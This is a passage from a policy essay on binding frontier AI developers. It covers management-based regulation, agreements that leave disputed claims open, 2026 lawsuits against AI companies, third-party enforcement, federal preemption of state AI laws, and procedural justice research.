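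All three conditions hold for some narrower problems. A county can limit a data centre's water use or noise and measure whether it complies. Coglianese and Crum, who think fixed limits are generally wrong for AI, would still allow some, such as requiring a chatbot to mention a crisis hotline when a user asks how to harm themselves. A rule against AI agents entering other organisations' systems without permission could also be fairly precise, because an agent either got in or didn't. Enforcing it would depend on someone noticing the break-in, but if the developer misses it, the victim can still report it, as Hugging Face did.

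Planning duties fit the larger risks better. Coglianese and Lazer, in *Management-Based Regulation*, recommend them where firms differ widely and regulators have trouble measuring results. Stavins and Miller's model adds another condition, uncertainty about how large the risk is. AI meets all of these conditions. But Bennear could tell that the planning laws had an effect, and later that it had faded, only because plants reported their releases separately from their plans. Catastrophic AI risk has no comparable measure, so a safety framework could turn into paperwork without anyone outside the company noticing. Expert reviewers with access to the company are therefore more important for AI than they were for factories.

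Planning can also be a step toward a limit. Stavins and Miller suggest using it to get some improvement while regulators find out whether a stricter standard is worthwhile. The American offshore regulator collects near-miss reports partly because they might reveal warning signs specific enough to regulate. A similar system for AI would cover incidents like the Hugging Face intrusion, which fell outside SB 53.

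## Whether parties whose authority is disputed can be bound

The factories that wrote pollution plans in the 1990s accepted that their state could make them do it. AI agreements rarely have that advantage, and people object to them for four different reasons:

- Some deny that a developer may make choices that affect everyone, however carefully it makes them.
- Some deny that a government speaks for its public, as voters in Ashville did when they rejected their council's deal.
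- The states and the federal government disagree about which of them has authority over AI.
- People whom an agreement should protect often have no right to enforce it.

Parties can bind themselves without settling any of the disputes over their authority, as long as the agreement preserves everyone's claims. This approach has limits, but it has worked in harder cases than AI.

### Agreements that leave the claims open

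By the 1950s seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica. The British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped, and the United States and the Soviet Union recognised no country's claim. Under Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, signing the treaty does not mean giving up a claim or accepting anyone else's, and nothing a country does while the treaty is in force can strengthen a claim. Without settling ownership, the twelve original signatories agreed to ban military bases and nuclear explosions, announce their expeditions in advance, and let one another's observers inspect any station at any time. Britain and Argentina both stayed in the treaty when they went to war over the Falkland Islands in 1982.

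Canada and the Haida Nation signed an agreement in 1993 to manage Gwaii Haanas, a protected area in the south of Haida Gwaii. It sets out each side's view of who owns the land in parallel columns, then creates a management board to which each side appoints the same number of members. The board had worked for three decades when British Columbia recognised Haida title in 2024. Consultation under the Haida ruling also goes ahead while title is still disputed.

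An AI agreement could contain similar clauses. A developer could agree to notify a state and undergo audits without the state conceding that the developer has any right to build the model. The developer could owe its reports to whichever government turns out to have authority, so that a court ruling on that question wouldn't end the duty to report. An attorney general could sign for the state without affecting residents' own claims. California's memorandum with OpenAI partly does this. The attorney general signed it for the people of the state but kept his rights in other litigation.

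Such clauses preserve the parties' legal arguments but don't protect what is in dispute. A clause reserving the public's right to object to a model does little once the developer has published the model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies. Antarctica was an easy case in that respect because nobody was ready to mine it. Nor can a clause give a signatory a power it lacks, so a council with no say over power plants can't guarantee a permit for one. And people who want the activity to stop gain little from a duty to give notice, which is designed for activities that will go ahead.

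### A company's right to decide

A company can have the legal right to make a decision without having a good claim to make it for everyone else. In 2026 the Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic objected to two uses, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to cut ties with the company, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, Judge Rita Lin permanently blocked the designation on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, but accepted that the department could choose another supplier.

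The ruling protects Anthropic's freedom to set limits and criticise the government, but it doesn't make Anthropic the right body to decide how much surveillance a democracy should have. Someone who welcomed the refusal might reasonably object when the same executives decide to train a more powerful model. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Nick Rowley, the lead attorney for the subscribers who accuse the four developers of illegally agreeing to slow down, objects to letting "private self-serving agreements" control AI safety. The case is ongoing, and *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that in November the judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the other defendants.

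Rowley's clients are suing because they think the companies agreed to slow down, while a second group of plaintiffs is suing because the companies have not stopped.

### The nonprofits' suit of November 2026

The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November 2026. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, filed the complaint for them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). The complaint relies heavily on the companies' own warnings, including a statement by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that there is about a 25% chance of AI's future going "really, really badly".

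EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) describes two court orders the nonprofits want. One would bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best one on the day of filing. The other would stop AI systems from independently conducting or directing research into more capable systems. Both would be substantive rules. In September, Florida's attorney general, who is also suing OpenAI, sought an order against developing new models without outside oversight, which is closer to a process obligation. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that the judge has yet to rule on his motion.

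The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, as the state's attorney general did when he sued OpenAI four days later. He doesn't have to show that the state lost anything, but private plaintiffs can sue only if they have "lost money or property" as a result of the practice, under the statute reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17204*. Until 2004 anyone could sue under this law on behalf of the general public. Critics complained that lawyers were using it to bring frivolous suits against small businesses without a client who had been harmed, and voters approved Proposition 64 to stop them.

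The leading case on how a campaign group can meet this test is the California Supreme Court's *Cal. Medical Assn. v. Aetna Health of Cal., Inc.* (2023). The health insurer Aetna had a policy of discouraging doctors from referring patients outside its network. The California Medical Association estimated that its staff spent 200 to 250 hours responding, by investigating the policy, writing a three-page guide for doctors and asking state regulators to act. The staff were salaried, so the association may not have spent any extra money, but the court held that the hours could still count as a loss because the association could have used them for something else. Harm to a group's members is not enough. The group must have a genuine mission that existed before the dispute, the practice must threaten that mission, and the time or money spent responding must be separate from what the group spends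 on the lawsuit.

The nonprofits seem to have written their complaint with this test in mind. EconoTimes mentions a claim that Irreplaceable shifted resources from other work to deal with AI risks, and HeadTopics' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX* attributes a similar claim to all the plaintiffs. The Alliance for Secure AI may have more trouble than the rest, because warning about AI is its normal work and it would have to show what else it gave up. Each group must also connect its loss to the practices it challenges. The time a charity's staff spend helping parents with today's chatbots isn't obviously a loss caused by systems that improve themselves.

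Even if the nonprofits clear this hurdle, they will only have won the right to be heard. In *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, a commentary on the complaint, Hetzscholdt (2026) finds the evidence of safety problems substantial but the case for a freeze much harder to make. He thinks the plaintiffs tend to treat incomplete understanding of a model as an inability to control it. The statute gives judges wide powers, including over a company that only "proposes to engage" in an unfair practice, according to Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 17203*. But a judge would have to define "more capable" and find someone to measure it, and California judges can decline to use this law when a case would have them set complex economic policy. Predicting how the court will rule is premature because Bot Mutiny found no ruling and no response from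 any defendant by 13 November.

A settlement could matter more than a verdict because it could bind the companies without anyone deciding whether they were entitled to build the models. Defendants often settle without admitting anything, and a judge can turn the terms into an order and punish anyone who breaks it. If the companies agreed to outside audits under such an order, the nonprofits could go back to court over a missed audit. Neither California's memorandum nor the White House accord gives a private group that power.

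### People whom a contract is meant to help

Someone who didn't sign a contract can sometimes sue to enforce it, as what lawyers call a third-party beneficiary. In *Lawrence v. Fox*, a New York case from 1859, Holly lent Fox $300, and Fox promised to pay the money to Lawrence, to whom Holly owed the same sum. Fox didn't pay, and the court let Lawrence sue him.

Courts are much less willing to let people enforce a promise that benefits the public at large. A water company in New York had a contract with a city to supply its hydrants. After a warehouse burned down, its owner sued the company, alleging that it had failed to keep up the water pressure. In 1928 Benjamin Cardozo, chief judge of the state's highest court, ruled that the owner could not sue, because the company had made its promise to the city and nothing in the contract suggested that it had also agreed to be liable to individual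 residents for fire damage.

California's Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Martinez v. Socoma Companies* (1974). Several companies had accepted federal money in return for hiring unemployed people in East Los Angeles, and residents sued because the companies had not provided the jobs. The court ruled against the residents, partly because the contracts already set out what the companies would owe the government if they failed. In *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019), the court adopted a test for when people outside a contract can sue to enforce it. They must show that they would benefit from the contract, that helping them was a motivating purpose of the parties, and that letting them sue fits the contract's objectives and the parties' reasonable expectations.

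ChatGPT users who sued to enforce California's memorandum would probably fail the last part of that test, because the parties left enforcement to a public official. The test cannot be applied to the White House accord, which has no counterparty.

Drafters could fix this in a sentence or two without letting forty million Californians sue. They could name a few bodies, such as a consumer group and a whistleblower organisation, and allow them only to ask a judge to order a step that the developer has missed. That would avoid Cardozo's main worry, because a developer ordered to produce a late report would owe no damages. Process obligations suit this kind of right better than substantive rules do, since a judge can order a company to publish a report without deciding how dangerous its model is.

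### California or Washington

The federal government has tried several ways to override state AI laws, but none had become a statute by early December 2026. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In December 2025 Trump signed an order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and barring states with "onerous" ones from some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer law, asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal regulation would override conflicting state laws.

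Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, has argued at each step that the administration lacks the power to override state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). He is right about the executive order, because a president can't displace state law alone. Federal law displaces state law when Congress passes a statute, or when an agency acts within powers that a statute gives it. It is less clear whether the FTC has such powers over AI, and no court has decided the question.

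Pressure has changed state laws anyway. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a law based on giving people notice, before any court had ruled on the suits that xAI and the Justice Department brought against the original. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed that large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. A House committee passed the bill without dissent, but it died in the state senate after the White House told the senate's majority leader that it was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

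Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's bill, now called the FRONTIER Act, is the proposal most likely to become law. Their June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July version would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. These are process obligations, although the bill calls them substantive. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53 among the clause's targets. Generally applicable laws would survive, so California's attorney general and the nonprofits could still use the Unfair Competition Law. States that lost their own rules could still opt in to enforcing the federal ones.

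Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and on the 19th Trahan changed the clause to "floor preemption", which would displace only state laws weaker than the federal one. She has not released the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. A floor would leave open who decides which law is stronger when, for example, a state requires reports on more kinds of incident but allows more time to file them.

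Both sides of the debate over federal preemption of state AI laws have a point. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, said at a panel on 1 December that conflicting state requirements burden smaller businesses most. Fiefia, on the same panel, objected to a three-year override, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, also reports that Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. Schruers's point about small businesses barely applies to those risks, because the laws on them cover only a few very large developers.

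A signed agreement may survive a federal override better than a state law would. In *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995), the US Supreme Court considered a comparable problem under a federal law that stops states from regulating airlines' prices, routes and services. Passengers angry about changes to a frequent-flyer scheme could not sue the airline under Illinois's consumer law, but they could sue it for breach of contract, because the state would then be enforcing the airline's own promise and not imposing a rule. If judges read the FRONTIER Act the same way, Congress could displace SB 53 and leave California's memorandum with OpenAI in place. OpenAI could reply that it signed under pressure from the state, which makes the promise look more like a rule imposed by the state.

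### When the office changes hands

An executive order lasts only as long as presidents want it to, as Biden's order on AI showed. An agreement with an office normally binds the next person to hold it. A new attorney general of California would inherit the right to sue OpenAI over the memorandum, but nobody could force them to use it. Democrats gained attorney general offices in five states in November, including Texas and Ohio, and officials who run on a promise to confront AI companies will read the same clauses differently from those who don't.

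Governments also have less power to bind their successors than developers might hope. In 1867 Mississippi's legislature gave a company the right to run a lottery for 25 years, but within a few years the state had banned lotteries. In *Stone v. Mississippi* (1880), the US Supreme Court ruled against the company because one legislature can't bargain away a later one's power to protect public health and morals. Courts do hold governments to many ordinary contracts, especially about money, so it isn't always clear which agreements bind later governments.

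This favours process obligations over promises not to regulate. A developer's agreement to notify whoever holds an office takes nothing away from future officials and gives them no reason to challenge it. Stokes County's promise to exempt Project Delta from future rules is more open to challenge, although North Carolina's law authorising such agreements should help the developer.

### Asking the public directly

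An elected official has permission to act for the public but may not share its views on AI, an issue that few voters had in mind until recently. Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967) distinguishes representatives whom people have authorised from representatives who resemble them. Organisers of a citizens' assembly aim for resemblance. They choose members by lottery, balance the group by age, sex and other traits, give members evidence and time to discuss it, and ask for recommendations.

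AI companies have run or paid for several exercises that borrow from this model:

| Exercise | Who took part | What the company did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta's forum on chatbots, October 2023 | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, chosen to resemble each population | Published the results |
| Anthropic's public constitution, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans, whom a survey company recruited to match the population | Trained an experimental model; later added one principle to Claude |
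| OpenAI's "democratic inputs" grants, 2023 | Ten research teams, with $100,000 each, from almost 1,000 applicants | Set up a team to continue the work |
| OpenAI's survey on model behaviour, 2025 | More than 1,000 people from several countries | Changed parts of its rules and declined other changes |

Meta's forum came closest to a real assembly. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran it as a deliberative poll, in which people answer questions, discuss the subject in small groups with experts available, and answer again. Majorities accepted chatbots that seem human as long as users know they are talking to a machine.

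Anthropic's exercise had the most direct effect on a model. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked people to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The resulting list shared about half its ideas with the one Anthropic had written. Anthropic trained one small model on each list. The two were about equally good at language and mathematics, but the model trained on the public's list showed less bias across nine social categories, such as age and disability. Anthropic did not release that model. In 2024 it added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for Claude 3.

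The exercises had enough participants to measure opinion, since a well-chosen sample of 1,000 gives results within about three percentage points. Their weakness was that each company chose the subject, and none of the four exercises asked whether the company should build more powerful models at all. None of the results were binding, as OpenAI made explicit when it announced its grants. The participants resembled the public, but the public had not authorised them to act for it, and the companies were free to take the suggestions they liked.

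In March 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers and selected about 450 people to discuss online how to stop fraudulent advertisements, many of which used faked images of celebrities. Four months later the legislature passed a law that makes large platforms verify who their advertisers are. The assembly's proposals became binding only because legislators with the authority to do so adopted them. A company could make a weaker commitment by signing a contract that obliges it to answer each recommendation by a deadline, as Meta must for its Oversight Board.

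### What fair treatment does to people who lose

Companies and governments have a reason to consult people even when they don't intend to change anything. The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker ran the founding experiments on procedural fairness in the early 1970s and collected them in *Procedural Justice* (1975). In one, students competed in a business game, and the experimenters accused one side of stealing the other's ideas and held a trial. In some trials each side had its own lawyer, and in others one lawyer presented both cases. The experimenters had fixed the verdicts in advance. Students whose side had its own lawyer were more satisfied with the verdict, whether they won or lost.

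Thibaut and Walker thought that people want control over the evidence because they expect it to improve the result. A later experiment showed that this can't be the whole explanation. Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley (1990) gave 179 students a work task with a target. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the target, some only afterwards, when it could make no difference, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still rated it fairer than those who never spoke.

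Tom Tyler studied the question outside the laboratory in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). He interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone about their dealings with the police and courts, and reinterviewed 804 of them a year later. Their views of the authorities depended more on whether they felt fairly treated than on whether they got what they wanted. Those who thought the authorities legitimate also reported breaking the law less often. Because this was a survey, people who already trusted the police may have remembered their treatment as fairer.

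Field experiments give mixed support to the idea that people think better of an authority that explains itself and asks for their views. In Brisbane, Lorraine Mazerolle and colleagues randomly assigned 60 roadside breath-test operations to ordinary practice or to a script in which officers did both. Drivers who heard the script thought better of the police, though only a small share returned the questionnaire. A similar trial in Scotland found no improvement in trust, and drivers' satisfaction fell.

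Robert MacCoun concluded in *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (2005) that if fair procedure makes people accept results they would otherwise resist, an authority can use it to win acceptance for bad ones. Jerald Greenberg's 1990 study of a manufacturer that cut wages by 15% for ten weeks at two of its plants shows how this might work. Management spent about an hour and a half explaining the cut and expressing regret at one plant, and about 15 minutes at the other. Theft by employees rose at both plants during the cut, but it rose much less where they had heard the full explanation, even though the cut was the same.

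The effect doesn't justify consulting badly. In Greenberg's case the company really had lost contracts, and the better explanation was also the more honest one. The danger is greatest when people can't judge the outcome for themselves, as the public usually can't when a developer says a model's risks are acceptable. If OpenAI held an excellent public forum on a release, participants might come away more confident in the model without learning anything about whether it was safe.

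Robert Folger and colleagues (1979) found that having a say could leave people more dissatisfied than having none if they then learned that someone else also thought the result unfair. Watchdogs such as Not For Private Gain provide that kind of outside opinion when they publish their own assessments. A company that wants honest trust should welcome these assessments, but one that wants only acquiescence has good reason to control what participants read.

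### Whether a signature confers legitimacy

Some critics would refuse to sign any agreement. They think that when a government negotiates with a developer over notice periods and board seats, it treats the company as the proper body to decide whether to build dangerous systems, and everyone else starts to do the same. Naomi Sayers made a similar complaint about consultation in Canada. On this view, signing itself causes the harm, and good obligations only make it worse because they make the company look responsible.

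Governments raised the same objection to the laws of war, fearing that accepting humanitarian duties towards rebels would amount to recognising them. The 1949 Geneva Conventions addressed this in Article 3, which sets minimum rules for civil wars and provides that applying them "shall not affect the legal status of the Parties to the conflict". More than 50 armed groups have since signed a pledge not to use anti-personnel mines. The Swiss organisation Geneva Call drew up the pledge and monitors whether they keep it. Signing it does not make a group a lawful government.

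The precedent supports the best reply to the critics, which is that a promise binds whoever makes it but doesn't prove that party's right to the position it holds. A squatter who agrees with the owner to repair the roof owes the repairs but still has no title to the house. If the owner refuses to deal with him, the squatter stays and the roof goes unrepaired. Similarly, a developer that already has the money, computers and staff will go on training models whether or not a state signs an agreement, and without one it answers to no one.

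The reply only partly answers the objection. Many governments have still refused to admit that Article 3 applied to rebellions against them, because they expected the public to draw conclusions that no legal clause could prevent. The comparison with the squatter also holds only if the owner can't evict him. California's attorney general was in a stronger position than that owner in October 2025. He could have held up OpenAI's restructuring, so his agreement not to object gave the company something it needed and did not yet have.
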